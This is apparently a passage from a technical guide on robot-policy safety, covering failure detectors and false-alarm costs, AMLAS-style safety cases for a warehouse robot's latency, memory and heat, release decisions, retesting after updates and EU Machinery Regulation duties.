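*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) also uses the policy's internal values but splits them into features that people can name, such as "gripper near the bowl". An alarm can then indicate whether the failure came from closing the gripper too early or from a wrong estimate of the bowl's position, which helps engineers fix the cause. With π0.5, the named features scored 0.991 at separating failures from successes, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The unsplit values scored 0.988 but gave twice as many false alarms.

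### What false alarms cost

The share of alarms that are real depends on how often the policy fails:

share of real alarms = p × d ÷ (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the share of tasks that fail, d is the share of failures the detector catches, and f is the false-alarm rate. If the illustrative robot failed at 5 percent of its tasks, and a detector caught 80 percent of the failures with a false-alarm rate of 10 percent, only 30 percent of the alarms would be real. This share falls as the policy improves.

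In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) calculated whether acting on such alarms is worthwhile. They saved the state of simulated robots at many points in each run, then restarted from those points to compare letting the policy continue with a scripted recovery in which the arm retreats before trying again. Of 66 failures by OpenVLA-OFT, only 14 contained a point from which continuing would probably have succeeded. Also allowing the scripted recovery raised the number to 34. The last such point typically came about a third of the way through the time allowed, and many alarms came after it.

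They also priced a simple response, which is to stop and reset the scene. One reset costs as much as ten typical successful runs. In their main test, 13.7 percent of runs failed, and stopping a failure immediately saved 0.227 resets' worth of time. A false alarm cost about 1.3 resets, because the robot had to start again on a task it would have completed. The highest false-alarm rate at which stopping pays is then

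(0.137 ÷ 0.863) × 0.227 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 2.8 percent

Across the two policies tested, the limit for a perfect detector was 2.0 to 3.3 percent. Real detectors have lower limits because they miss failures and react late. The table shows a simple detector that raises an alarm when the arm stops making progress.

| Policy | Failures caught | False alarms | Highest false-alarm rate that pays |
|---|---|---|---|
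| OpenVLA-OFT | 88% | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| π0.5 | 52% | 7.0% | 0.5% |

A detector that reads the policy's internal values was set to a false alarm rate of 5 percent, but its rate on new data was 26.5 percent. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also show how a detector can look better than it is. All the failures in their data ran until time expired, so counting elapsed steps was enough to separate failures from successes perfectly. Teams should therefore compare detectors at the same early point in each run.

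This calculation counts only the time lost to a failure. If each failure also broke goods worth as much as one reset, and an immediate stop prevented that damage, a false-alarm rate of up to about 13 percent would be acceptable for a detector that catches every failure. A team has to redo the calculation with its own figures for lost time and damage before it decides what an alarm should trigger. A slow retreat or a request for help may be worthwhile at a false-alarm rate too high to justify a full reset.

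The maker should not rely on these detectors at all to prevent injuries. They miss too many failures, and detectors that read the policy's internal values normally run on the same chip as the policy, so a hung GPU would stop both.

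## Building the safety case from the test results

A test log supports a claim only as part of an argument. Suppose that in the slowest of 299 stopping trials, the robot takes 318 ms to start braking. To use this log as evidence that the shipped robots start braking within 350 ms, the team also has to argue that the robot on the test rig behaves like the shipped robots, and that the trials covered the conditions those robots will meet.

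### AMLAS and the deployed computer

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is the University of York's method for building such an argument. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) divides it into six stages: scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage has an argument pattern, a GSN diagram with blanks for the details of a particular system. The target computer matters mainly in verification and deployment.

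In the verification stage, the team needs both a good test result and an argument that the test platform is "sufficiently representative of the operational platform". Results from a data-center GPU may partly support that argument for task success, but *LoopQ*'s timings on three chips showed that they don't support it for latency.

The deployment stage has four parts that concern hardware:

1. The team records its deployment assumptions in a log. These cover the computer, the sensors, the software libraries and the inputs the model is likely to receive.
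2. It checks the real platform against the log. If something differs, such as the version of a library, the team has to show that the difference does not break a safety requirement.
3. It writes an integration test plan with the tests, the expected outcomes and the reasons why the tests are sufficient, then carries it out on the deployment platform.
4. It arranges monitoring, so that someone or something notices when an assumption stops being true.

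In an example from Paterson and colleagues, a road-sign detector runs on the computer listed in the log, but that computer's software library stores the weights with fewer bits than the library used in training. The team therefore reruns its verification tests on the deployment hardware. A maker that checked only the chip's model number would have missed the change.

The original *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) is more explicit about timing. One of its examples requires the worst-case execution time of a vehicle's control loop to stay within its limit in every test scenario. It also warns that waiting for data from an external network may slow the output too much. It calls for tests on the actual target, or with the target hardware connected to a simulator, wherever possible.

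A team can follow AMLAS and still overlook timing, because its minimum requirements cover only performance and robustness. In the road-sign example, the detector must recognize a stop sign in 95 percent of the frames taken within 80 m of it. A car at 15 m/s covers 80 m in 5.3 seconds. In that time the detector processes 160 frames at 30 frames a second but only about ten at 2 frames a second, and it could meet the 95 percent requirement at either rate. Paterson and colleagues take the frame rate into account when they derive the requirement, so the frame rate belongs in the log of assumptions.

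AMLAS also has a narrower scope than its name suggests. Paterson and colleagues wrote it mainly for supervised learning in perception and prediction. They leave reinforcement learning to future work and do not focus on generative models, such as large language models. A VLA trained on recorded demonstrations fits only in part, because it learns from labeled examples but contains a language model and outputs movements. A walking policy trained by reinforcement learning fits less well.

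In *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) adapt the method to reinforcement learning. They replace the training data sets with plans for training and testing in a simulator, and they log sequences of bad behavior instead of single wrong outputs. They demonstrate the adapted method on a simulated vehicle and leave tests on a physical robot to later work. Their outline of the deployment stage doesn't include a log of hardware assumptions, so the maker of a walking robot should add that step from the 2025 version of AMLAS. Both AMLAS and this adaptation cover only the learned component. For the complete robot, York has separate guidance, which Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) updated in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*.

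### An argument about late and missing commands

The fragment below applies these ideas to the illustrative robot. G marks a goal, S a strategy, Sn a solution (an item of evidence), C context, A an assumption and J a justification. R1 is the release build.

- G1: Within the operating envelope, a late or missing policy command does not cause the robot to drive into a person.
  - C1: Build R1 on the shipping computer, with the shipping battery and cooling.
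  - C2: Envelope: speed up to 1.0 m/s, air at the heat sink from 5 to 45 °C, battery charge of at least 20 percent, shifts of up to eight hours, dry level floor.
  - A1: People stand still and come into view at least 0.60 m ahead.
  - S1: Argue over each way in which the computer could delay, lose or spoil a stop command.
    - J1: The hazard analysis traced unsafe stop commands to these causes.
    - G2 (behavior): When an image shows a person in the robot's path, R1 commands a stop.
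      - Sn1: Comparison of R1 with the trained model on recorded images of people.
      - Sn2: Log of closed-loop trials on the target computer.
      - C3: Camera settings and image processing as listed for R1.
      - A2: The recordings represent the lighting, clothing and shelves in the warehouse.
    - G3 (latency): The robot starts to brake within 350 ms of a person coming into view.
      - J2: This leaves 0.25 m of the 0.60 m for braking.
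      - Sn3: Log of 299 stopping trials with all the robot's programs running.
      - Sn4: Timing analysis of the watchdog, set to 315 ms.
      - C4: Timing runs from the switch on the dummy's panel to the change in motor current.
      - A3: The camera and motor controller clocks agree to within 5 ms.
    - G4 (memory): At least 1,000 MB of memory stays free throughout a shift.
      - Sn5: Memory log from the soak tests.
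      - Sn6: Log of 59 policy reloads with the other programs running.
      - C5: Swapping is off.
      - A4: Staff restart the robot before every shift.
    - G5 (power and heat): No policy call takes longer than 143 ms at any permitted temperature or battery charge.
      - Sn7: Log of the hot soak test.
      - Sn8: Log of the cold test on a low battery.
      - C6: Final covers and fan settings.
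      - A5: Staff clean the air filters every month.
    - G6 (recovery): If commands stop or become too old, the robot brakes and stays still until it has permission to move.
      - Sn9: Fault-injection log.
      - Sn10: Records of the watchdog's startup test.
      - C7: The watchdog runs on the motor controller, with its own processor and memory.
      - A6: The robot can stand still safely anywhere on its routes.
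    - G7 (platform): The robots in the tests represent the robots that will ship.
      - Sn11: File checksums and parts lists of the test robots.
      - Sn12: Comparison of the shipping platform with the deployment assumptions log.
      - C8: Test robots from three production batches.
      - A7: The supplier does not change the heat sink or memory chips without notice.

G3 needs both of its solutions. The stopping trials measure the complete path from camera to motors, but 299 trials without a failure cannot rule out a failure rate of up to 1 percent. The watchdog analysis covers slow calls that never occurred in the trials. The watchdog does not check whether a command that arrives on time is correct, so the argument also needs G2.

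### A gap between separate tests

Suppose all the tests behind this fragment pass. The table gives the worst stopping distance under each condition, calculated with the earlier formula. On a low battery the motors brake at only 1.8 m/s², so braking takes 0.278 m instead of 0.25 m.

| Condition | Inference | Reaction time | Braking rate | Stopping distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 90 ms | 253 ms | 2.0 m/s² | 0.503 m |
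| Hot chip | 115 ms | 293 ms | 2.0 m/s² | 0.543 m |
| Little free memory | 108 ms | 279 ms | 2.0 m/s² | 0.529 m |
| Low battery | 110 ms | 283 ms | 1.8 m/s² | 0.561 m |
| All three, without the watchdog | 153 ms | 369 ms | 1.8 m/s² | 0.647 m |
| All three, with the watchdog | 153 ms | 350 ms | 1.8 m/s² | 0.628 m |

Each condition alone leaves at least 3.9 cm to spare. If the three delays add up, inference takes 153 ms, over the 143 ms limit. The watchdog then starts the brakes by 350 ms, as intended, but the robot still travels 2.8 cm too far. The error is in J2, which allows 0.25 m for braking. That figure assumes a braking rate of 2.0 m/s², which the fragment does not list as an assumption.

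The three conditions are also likely to occur together. As a shift goes on, the enclosure warms up, the leak takes more memory and the battery drains, so all three are at their worst in the last hour of a hot day. Multiplying their small probabilities as if the conditions were independent would greatly underestimate the risk.

The sum of 153 ms is a guess. If each condition slows the policy by the same proportion as before, the delays multiply and inference takes 169 ms. The delays could also overlap, in which case inference would take less than 153 ms. To find out, the team has to run the robot through a full shift at 45 °C, fill its memory to the 1,000 MB limit, let the battery fall to 20 percent and then repeat the stopping trials. Paterson and colleagues recommend a similar approach for perception, using test images that combine fog, low light and a partly hidden sign.

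The team has several ways to close the gap. It can lower the watchdog's threshold to 280 ms, which brings the distance down to 0.593 m. But on a hot chip commands already reach an age of 273 ms, so slightly slow calls would keep stopping the robot. It can send the robot to charge earlier, before its braking weakens. Or it can lower the top speed to 0.9 m/s, which gives

0.9 × 0.350 + 0.9² ÷ (2 × 1.8) = 0.540 m

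The speed limit leaves the most margin and is easy to enforce in the motor controller. The team changes the speed in C2, corrects J2 and adds a branch under S1:

- G8 (combined stress): The robot stops within 0.60 m when heat, low memory and a low battery coincide.
  - Sn13: Log of 299 stopping trials at the end of hot shifts.
  - C9: Speed limit of 0.9 m/s, enforced by the motor controller.
  - A8: The robot brakes at 1.8 m/s² or more at any permitted charge and load.

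Collecting 299 trials at the end of real shifts, one per shift, would take months. The team can run many trials in one evening if it keeps the robot hot and the battery low. It should repeat them over several shifts and on several robots, because trials from one evening share the same chip, battery and air temperature.

### How reviewers attack a case

In safety engineering, a defeater is a reason to doubt a claim. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) traces defeaters to causes that include wrong assumptions, incomplete evidence and unforeseen interactions. Its example is the claim that a drone can fly safely in the current wind, which fails if there is unexpected turbulence higher up. Engineers find defeaters by checking where the argument could be wrong, whereas they build a fault tree by working back from an accident to the events that could cause it.

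A reviewer can challenge the safety case most directly with counter-evidence. Suppose the raw data behind Sn3 contain a 300th trial that took 380 ms, which the team removed because someone had bumped the rig. The reviewer would ask for proof of the bump and whether the team looked as hard for reasons to remove fast trials. If the trial should have been included, the 299-trial rule no longer supports the 1 percent claim.

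A reviewer can also look for unstated assumptions, like the braking rate in J2. One way to find them is to ask what would change each number in the argument. The 0.25 m, for example, also depends on the load, the tires and the floor.

Evidence from the wrong build may be the easiest fault to miss. If an engineer recompiled the inference engine after the stopping trials, the timing may differ even though the weights and version number are the same. The reviewer should compare the checksums in each log with those of R1. Results from a test robot with an open cover or a laboratory power supply are also evidence from the wrong build.

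Sn1 cannot reveal the trained model's own mistakes, because it compares R1 with that model. Lee and colleagues note that AI developers often infer safety from a comparison with an existing system that nobody certified. G2 therefore needs human-labeled images as well as the trained model's answers.

After reviewing 46 papers, Gohar and colleagues drew up 16 criteria for documenting a defeater and grouped them under six questions. A card for the braking problem might look like this.

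| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| What? | The robot may brake more weakly than G3 assumes. A reviewer noticed that Sn3 used charged batteries. |
| When? | Build R1, in the review before release |
| Who? | An outside reviewer with experience of motor drives |
| Why? | At 1.8 m/s² the robot could hit a person whom it should have avoided. |
| Where? | Battery and motor controller, at the end of a hot shift |
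| How? | Limit the speed to 0.9 m/s and run the combined test. Reopen the card if the battery type changes. Remaining risk: an aged battery may weaken braking further. |

The team should keep cards for challenges it rejected, with the reasons, so that later reviewers can check them. Gohar and colleagues have tried the format on two case studies but have not yet tested it with users, so it is unclear how much it improves reviews. Good reviews are slow with or without the cards because, as *LLMs as Judges* (2025) points out, reviewers mostly work by hand and a large case can run to hundreds of pages.

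### Paperwork and confirmation bias

Critics of safety cases argue that a team asked to show that a robot is safe will tend to look for supporting evidence and stop when it has enough. For example, the team might run timing tests on a cool robot for half an hour and never check for thermal throttling. The finished document may then reassure everyone without leading to any changes.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan discuss this problem for advanced AI models in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Safety engineers have names for it, including "paper safety" for cases that merely rubber-stamp a decision and "shelf-ware" for cases that nobody reads after approval. Feakins and colleagues also cite Greenblatt, an AI alignment researcher who argues that safety cases harm developers' reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence.

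They reply that a proper safety case comes from managing risk from the first design decisions until the product's retirement. An aircraft is safe to fly because engineers reduced its risks throughout development, and test flights without a crash are only one part of the evidence. On this view, the critics are right about safety cases that a team writes just before release. If the illustrative robot's team had begun its case early, it would have considered walking people before choosing a design with no scanner.

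Describing good practice does not ensure that teams follow it. A more practical safeguard is to have different people try to break the system. Imrie and colleagues have a separate team write the final verification plan, which the developers cannot see. Their simulated vehicle had to reach its goal in at least 60 percent of missions and spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones. In the developers' 1,000 trials, it reached the goal 60.2 percent of the time and averaged 15.9 steps in those zones. It also passed the other team's 500 random trials. But it failed both requirements when that team ran 250 trials starting close to an obstacle, reaching the goal 57.6 percent of the time and averaging 23.5 steps in unsafe zones.

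The developers' passing figures were weak evidence too. With 1,000 trials, a result of 60.2 percent is consistent with a true rate just under 58 percent. An average of 15.9 steps also doesn't show that the vehicle stayed below 20 on every mission. Writing the argument down makes such mistakes easier to find because it puts the claim next to its evidence.

### Putting numbers on confidence

Reviewers may still disagree about how strongly a case supports its top claim. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) divides methods for judging that support into qualitative ones, such as searching for defeaters, and quantitative ones, which calculate a number.

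Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, give each claim three values that add up to 1: belief, disbelief and uncertainty. With r results for a claim and s against it, the usual formulas are

belief = r ÷ (r + s + 2)

disbelief = s ÷ (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 ÷ (r + s + 2)

Each step in the argument also gets a rating, because evidence may be true without establishing the claim above it. In the worked example, Herd and colleagues give every step a belief of 0.95. With beliefs of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 in three items of evidence, the top claim has a belief of 0.74, a disbelief of 0.05 and an uncertainty of 0.21. Even with complete belief in all three items, belief in the top claim would be only 0.86.

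For G3, the 299 clean trials give a belief of 0.993. If the step from the trials to the claim is rated 0.95, belief in G3 is about 0.94, or 0.92 with only 59 trials. If a skeptical reviewer rated the step 0.80 because all the trials used charged batteries, belief would fall to 0.79 even with 299 trials. The expert's judgment of this step therefore affects the result far more than 240 extra trials.

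Herd and colleagues also acknowledge that several of the calculations assume independent evidence, and that real evidence often isn't independent. If the team combines two logs of 59 trials each, the uncertainty drops from 0.033 to 0.017. But if both logs come from one robot with an unusually good heat sink, the second provides little information about the other robots.

The effort needed to quantify confidence in a safety case is also in dispute. *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (Diemert and Weber, 2026) cites an earlier review by Graydon and Holloway that found no empirical evidence that such methods remain practical for large arguments. It estimates that, for a case with about 350 elements, Diemert and Weber's own method, Certus, would take 13 hours, a method based on Bayesian networks 14 hours, and one based on Dempster-Shafer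 theory, a generalization of probability, 26 hours.

These figures come from a model that assumes judging one item of evidence takes five minutes. For Certus, judging the evidence accounts for 11 of the 13 hours. Five minutes may be enough to check a signature, but not to examine the log of an eight-hour thermal test. If each of the 132 items took an hour, the total would be about 134 hours.

The calculation is most useful for comparing parts of a case. If changing one step's rating changes the result a lot, the team knows to test that step next. A rule such as "release at 0.90" would be a mistake, because people can reach 0.90 by adjusting ratings that nobody can measure.

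### A published safety case for a driving VLA

Safety cases for VLAs are only beginning to appear. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) develops one for SimLingo, a VLA that drives a simulated car and takes instructions in ordinary language. The paper lists nine driving situations, such as overtaking, reversing and waiting at an intersection, and analyzes what could happen if a passenger gave a dangerous instruction in each.

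The result is two argument patterns. The Reject Instruction pattern supports the claim that the car refuses dangerous instructions, and the Accept Adequate Instructions pattern supports the claim that it carries out safe ones. The two balance each other, since a car that refused every instruction would satisfy the first pattern but be useless. The fragment for the illustrative robot has no counterpart to the second pattern, so a robot that braked all the time would satisfy G1.

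The patterns cover dangerous instructions, a hazard that is missing from the robot's fragment even though a warehouse worker could give one. They do not cover the computer. Their stated context is the CARLA driving simulator, with a camera as the sensor. The argument sets no limits on latency, memory, power or heat, and it does not cover recovery from a software crash. Latency matters because a correct refusal can come too late. At 50 km/h, a car that takes half a second to refuse an unsafe lane change travels 7 m in that time and may already have begun the maneuver.

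A maker could add the missing hardware part without redesigning the patterns. Below "the car rejects dangerous instructions", it would add a deadline for the refusal and the branches used in the robot's fragment: latency, memory, power and heat, recovery, and platform. Yu and colleagues plan to extend their patterns to topics including ambiguous or hostile instructions, conflicting sensor data and ethical decisions, but they do not list hardware.

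### The release decision

The people who decide on release should not be responsible for the delivery date, and they should set the acceptance limits before seeing the results. According to *LLMs as Judges*, certification authorities accept a case if it has no major flaws in its reasoning or weaknesses in its evidence. In practice, there are three possible decisions.

| Decision | When it is justified |
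|---|---|
| Release | The evidence supports every claim across the whole envelope the customer needs, and no open defeater could lead to an injury. |
| Release with limits | The evidence supports a narrower envelope, and the robot or the site can enforce it. |
| Refuse | An assumption is false in the intended use, a dangerous failure has no explanation, or nobody can enforce the necessary limits. |

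The choice between a limited release and a refusal often depends on whether the limits can be enforced. The motor controller can hold the robot to 0.9 m/s, and a temperature sensor can stop it when the air gets too hot, but an instruction in the manual can't ensure that people stand still.

If the first customer wants the illustrative robot in aisles where people walk, the answer has to be no, because A1 is false there. Even at 0.9 m/s, the robot would need to detect a person walking toward it from at least 1.9 m away, but people can appear at 0.60 m. Slowing down does not solve the problem, because a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 0.56 m in the 350 ms before the robot starts to brake, which limits the robot to about 3 cm/s.

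A second customer has a fenced aisle with a gate that cuts the drive power before anyone can enter. The maker could approve a limited release there, at 0.9 m/s, in air up to 45 °C, and with a restart before every shift. The gate becomes the main protection and needs its own evidence, including a procedure to check that the aisle is empty before the robot restarts. To sell to the first customer, the maker would have to fit a safety scanner that detects walking people from far enough away, and write a new safety argument based on it.

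G1 also covers only one hazard. Before either customer gets a robot, the maker needs similar arguments about falling crates and the moving arm. The release record should then list the build, the envelope, each assumption and the person responsible for it, and any remaining risks and the name of the person who accepted them.

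## Retesting after changes and checking assumptions in service

The limited release for the fenced aisle covers one build, R1, on one set of hardware, at up to 0.9 m/s. Eventually a supplier will replace a part, a security fix will arrive or the customer will want a new task. Paterson and colleagues point out that a safety argument is valid only while its stated context remains true. It can therefore stop being valid even if the robot is unchanged, for example when the customer moves a shelf and people then come into view at 0.50 m instead of 0.60 m.

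### Which evidence a change affects

Most changes invalidate only part of the evidence. In an impact analysis, the team traces a change through the safety argument to find every claim that depends on what changed. The table gives a starting point for this analysis.

| Change | Claims affected | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New weights, same network design | Behavior; sometimes latency and memory | Recorded images of people, overflow check, closed-loop trials, timing under load |
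| Driver, compiler or inference engine | Latency, memory, heat, recovery; behavior if outputs differ | Output comparison, timing under load, memory soak, reloads, hot soak, hung graphics chip |
| Power mode | Latency, power and heat | Timing under load, hot and cold soaks |
| Added process | Latency, memory, heat | Timing under load, memory log over a full shift, hot soak |
| Substitute memory part | Latency, data errors, heat | Memory speed, error-correction check, timing under load, hot soak |
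| Different enclosure | Heat; behavior if the camera window changes | Hot soak, stopping trials at the hottest point |
| New task or site | Possibly all | Hazard analysis, then the tests it calls for |
| New robot body | All | Everything, starting with the hazard analysis |

Small changes can have wide effects. Suppose a replacement memory chip has the same capacity but 10 percent less bandwidth. If memory bandwidth limits the speed of the whole policy call, inference time rises from 90 to 100 ms. The illustrative robot starts a call every 100 ms, so its computer would have no idle time and would run hotter.

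Changing the robot's body affects every claim in the safety case, even if the weights stay the same. *The Qualification Doesn't Transfer* (Reichwein, 2026) discusses Gemini Robotics 2, a Google DeepMind model released in July 2026. The same weights control a humanoid with either of two types of hand and a fixed robot with two arms. A different hand changes the grip force and where the hand can trap fingers, so the maker has to reconsider the guards and the stopping time.

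### A driver update that changes only the timing

Suppose a new graphics driver fixes a security flaw. The team replays 36,000 recorded inputs, and every output matches R1's bit for bit. Most calls still take 90 ms. But about once in 2,000 calls, the driver pauses to reorganize its memory and the call takes 190 ms.

These pauses raise the mean latency by only 0.05 ms and leave the p99 unchanged. A benchmark of 100 calls has about a 5 percent chance of including one. In an hour of operation there are about 18, and during each one the age of the current command reaches

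33 + 100 + 190 + 10 = 333 ms

The watchdog acts at 315 ms, so the robot brakes in time. But if every third stop requires a manual reset, staff have to reset the robot about every ten minutes and may ask the maker to raise the threshold.

At 0.9 m/s there is some room to do so. With a threshold of 350 ms, braking starts within 385 ms and the robot stops in

0.9 × 0.385 + 0.9² ÷ (2 × 1.8) = 0.572 m

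This is within the 0.60 m of clearance. But on a hot chip, an ordinary call takes 115 ms. If the pause adds 100 ms, the command age reaches 373 ms and the stops return every hot afternoon. It would be better to keep the old driver, block the route an attacker could use, and wait for a corrected version.

Because the outputs match, the team can keep most of its evidence about behavior while it repeats the tests of timing, memory, heat and recovery.

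### Full retesting or selected tests

Repeating every test after every change can catch interactions that nobody expected, but it is slow, and robots may run with a known security flaw while they wait for the update. Good builds also fail by chance. A build that fails one stop in 1,000 has a 26 percent chance of at least one failure in 299 trials. A team that repeats the full set every month will be tempted to rerun failed tests until they pass.

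Selecting tests by impact analysis is faster, but it works only if the team knows which claims depend on which parts of the system. Impact analysis would have missed the braking rate, which was missing from the first version of the robot's argument. Even if each analysis has only a 2 percent chance of overlooking an affected claim, the chance of at least one such mistake in 30 updates is 45 percent.

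Small losses can also add up. Suppose the team accepts any build that is at most 10 ms slower than the last. Seven updates that each add 8 ms would all pass, but together they would raise inference time from 90 to 146 ms, over the 143 ms limit. The team should compare each build with the fixed limits and R1 as well as the previous build.

Some of this retesting can be automated. In a March 2026 article, van der Zwaan argues that makers can no longer certify a product and then freeze its software tools, because security patches keep coming. The article recommends running tests automatically after a tool update or configuration change, and on a regular schedule. Van der Zwaan works for Solid Sands, which sells test suites for compilers and code libraries, but the advice suits output comparisons and timing logs. Hot soaks and stopping trials still need people and equipment.

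A reasonable compromise is to run a fixed set of tests after every change, use impact analysis to select others, and run the full test campaign once a year. The fixed set could include replaying the recorded inputs, an hour of timing under full load, 59 stopping trials and the main fault injections. If the yearly campaign finds a fault that the selected tests missed, the team should correct its list of dependencies and recheck every build released since the previous campaign.

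### What to log in service

Tests before release cannot show whether the assumptions will stay true, so the robot has to keep checking them. The table gives possible limits for the illustrative robot, assuming a chip that throttles at 90 °C. "Old build" means robots that have not yet received the update.

| Measurement | When to slow or stop the robot | When to stop further rollout |
|---|---|---|
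| Command age | Brake at 315 ms | Ages over 280 ms are twice as common as on the old build |
| Missed deadlines (calls over 143 ms) | Slow to 0.5 m/s after three in a minute | Any unexplained miss inside the operating envelope |
| Chip temperature | Slow at 85 °C, park at 87 °C | 3 °C hotter than the old build in the same air and on the same task |
| Clock speed | Slow if it falls below the lowest speed tested | Any unexplained drop inside the envelope |
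| Free memory | Park and restart below 1,000 MB | Memory use grows by more than 210 MB an hour |
| Watchdog trips | Wait for a person after the third in an hour | More frequent than on the old build, by a margin set beforehand |
| Restarts | Keep the motors off until a person resets the robot | Two unplanned restarts with the same cause |

At 0.5 m/s, the robot has more than a second to react, so slowing down is an adequate response to a few late calls. The limits for stopping a rollout are stricter because they are meant to detect when the test results no longer apply to the robots in service. For example, memory use could grow by 375 MB an hour and still leave 1,000 MB free after an eight-hour shift, but the limit is 210 MB an hour, the upper estimate from the soak test.

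The robot can log every command age, since at four bytes each, the ages from an eight-hour shift take up only about 1.2 MB. The motor controller should keep its own record of watchdog trips, in case the main computer crashes before it saves them.

Computer logs do not cover assumptions about people and the site, so someone also has to check that the gate still cuts the drive power and that nobody has found a way around it.

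The European Union's Machinery Regulation also requires the robot to log interventions in its software, and the log of safety software versions must remain available for five years after each upload. A maker that has reason to believe its robots do not conform to the regulation must correct, withdraw or recall them. If the robots also endanger people, the maker must inform the national authorities immediately. A fault that halts a rollout may therefore legally oblige the maker to act on robots that already have the update.

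### Ageing hardware

Dust blocks filters and heat sinks, fans wear out, and the thermal paste between the chip and its heat sink dries. All of these raise the thermal resistance between the chip and the air. Suppose the robot ships with a thermal resistance of 1.6 °C/W and its chip draws 23 W on average. In 45 °C air, the chip settles at 82 °C. If the resistance rises by a quarter to 2.0 °C/W, the chip would reach 91 °C at the same power, so it throttles.

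A temperature alarm may not reveal worn cooling in winter, because in 20 °C air the affected chip reaches only 66 °C. The robot can detect the wear by calculating thermal resistance during steady work from its own temperature and power readings. The maker could require maintenance when the resistance reaches 1.7 °C/W, at which the chip would reach 84 °C on the hottest permitted day. A sensor on the heat sink helps find the cause. If the temperature difference between the chip and the heat sink has grown, the thermal paste is the likely problem, and cleaning the filter won't help.

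Batteries weaken as their internal resistance rises. With the cold, nearly empty battery in the earlier example, the total resistance has to stay below (21 − 12) ÷ 80 = 0.11 Ω to keep the computer running. The robot can estimate this resistance from the voltage drop each time it accelerates.

The robot should also log its deceleration when braking. At 0.9 m/s, with braking starting after 350 ms, it needs at least 1.42 m/s² to stop within 0.60 m. The safety case assumes 1.8 m/s², so the maker still has some margin if it acts as soon as the logged deceleration drops below 1.8 m/s².

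### Staged rollout and return to an earlier build

In a staged rollout, a few robots receive the new build first. Suppose the maker has 500 robots that each work eight hours a day. Five run the update for a five-day week, or 200 robot-hours, without a watchdog trip. By the 3/n rule, the true rate could still be as high as one trip in 67 robot-hours, or 60 a day across the fleet. A week with 50 robots and no trips would lower this bound to six a day.

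The first robots to receive an update should include some of the oldest and dustiest, and some from each memory supplier. They should also work where a gate or scanner protects people, because a rollout must not test an update's safety on a customer's staff. A build installed in January has not yet run through a summer, so the maker should keep comparing logs until it has.

Each robot should keep its previous software build so that it can return to that version, a step called rollback. Rollback can fail if the old software cannot read a map that the new software saved. It can also leave the robot running a mix of old and new software that nobody has tested. If an update changes the policy, the driver and the motor controller's software, there are eight combinations of old and new versions, and the team may have tested only two, so the robot should switch all three together. Rollback also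 brings back any security flaw that the update fixed, and if the robot's memory chip has been replaced, the old build may never have run on the new one.

Updating a robot while it works is dangerous. Restarting the policy leaves the arm without new commands, perhaps while it holds a crate, and loading a second copy of the policy can exhaust the memory. The Regulation forbids unexpected starts, as well as uncontrolled changes to a machine's parameters that could create a hazard. The robot can download an update during a shift if the latency tests included downloads. It should install the update only when it is parked with an empty gripper, a charged battery and its motors off. It should then check the files and the watchdog and wait for a person's permission to move. Staff also need to know how the robot's behavior has changed, for example if it used to pause at the end of an aisle and now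 turns at once.

### When an update is a substantial modification

The Regulation treats a physical or digital change as a substantial modification only if it meets all four of these conditions:

- It takes place after the robot has gone on the market or into service.
- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
- The robot then needs guards or protective devices that require a change to its safety control system, or extra measures to keep it stable or strong enough.

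A driver update that the maker planned from the start does not meet the second condition, but the maker remains responsible for it. According to the recitals (Council of the European Union, 2023), the original risk assessment should cover software updates foreseen at the time of sale. The Regulation does not specify how detailed the plan has to be, but a vague statement that "the policy may change" might not be enough.

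A warehouse company might install its own policy so that a robot can work outside the fence. If the robot then needs a laser scanner connected to its safety controller, the change is probably substantial. In that case, the company takes on the manufacturer's duties for the modified robot. It has to assess the risks, prepare the documentation, carry out the conformity assessment and declare on its sole responsibility that the robot complies.

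The legal test for a substantial change is narrower than the engineering test for when to retest. Suppose the customer adds a logging tool that makes the policy miss deadlines. This increases the risk and invalidates the safety case, but the remedy is to remove the tool. The change is probably not substantial, because the robot needs no new guard, but that doesn't justify skipping the retest.

The threshold is different for importers and distributors, who take on the manufacturer's duties after any modification that might affect compliance. A non-professional who modifies a robot for personal use does not take on these duties. Repairs that do not affect compliance are not substantial modifications. Someone who modifies a robot in a larger assembly does not have to retest machines that the change does not affect.

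Murphy notes that when several firms modify a complex machine, each is responsible for its own part, and that separating these responsibilities can be difficult. This could be especially hard on a robot's computer. If one firm changes the policy's weights and another adds a camera program, the robot may meet its deadline with either change alone but miss it with both.

Official guidance on substantial modification is late. The Machinery Regulation Editorial Group's *Status report following Editorial Group meeting on 09.04.2026* (2026) describes "slow progress" after two meetings on the subject. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the European Commission had released four chapters of its guide by 11 November 2026, and none covered substantial modification.

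Once the Regulation applies, anyone who substantially modifies a robot sold under the old Directive will probably have to make it meet the Regulation, because the law treats them as the robot's manufacturer.

### Publishing the evidence, and keeping up with updates

Buyers and researchers rarely see the test results behind a robot. In *Deployment intelligence for physical AI*, Ando proposes that papers on robot policies include a standard "deployment-evidence card". Besides task success, the card would give the p99 latency, energy per task, the onset of thermal throttling and how often people had to intervene. It would also report how much of the system the team retested after an update and whether rollback worked. Authors would write "not measured" where they have no result, so that readers do not assume the system passed a test that was never run.

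Ando, who works at Panasonic, also argues against averaging the results. Poor evidence on safety, security or updates should block deployment however well the robot performs its tasks.

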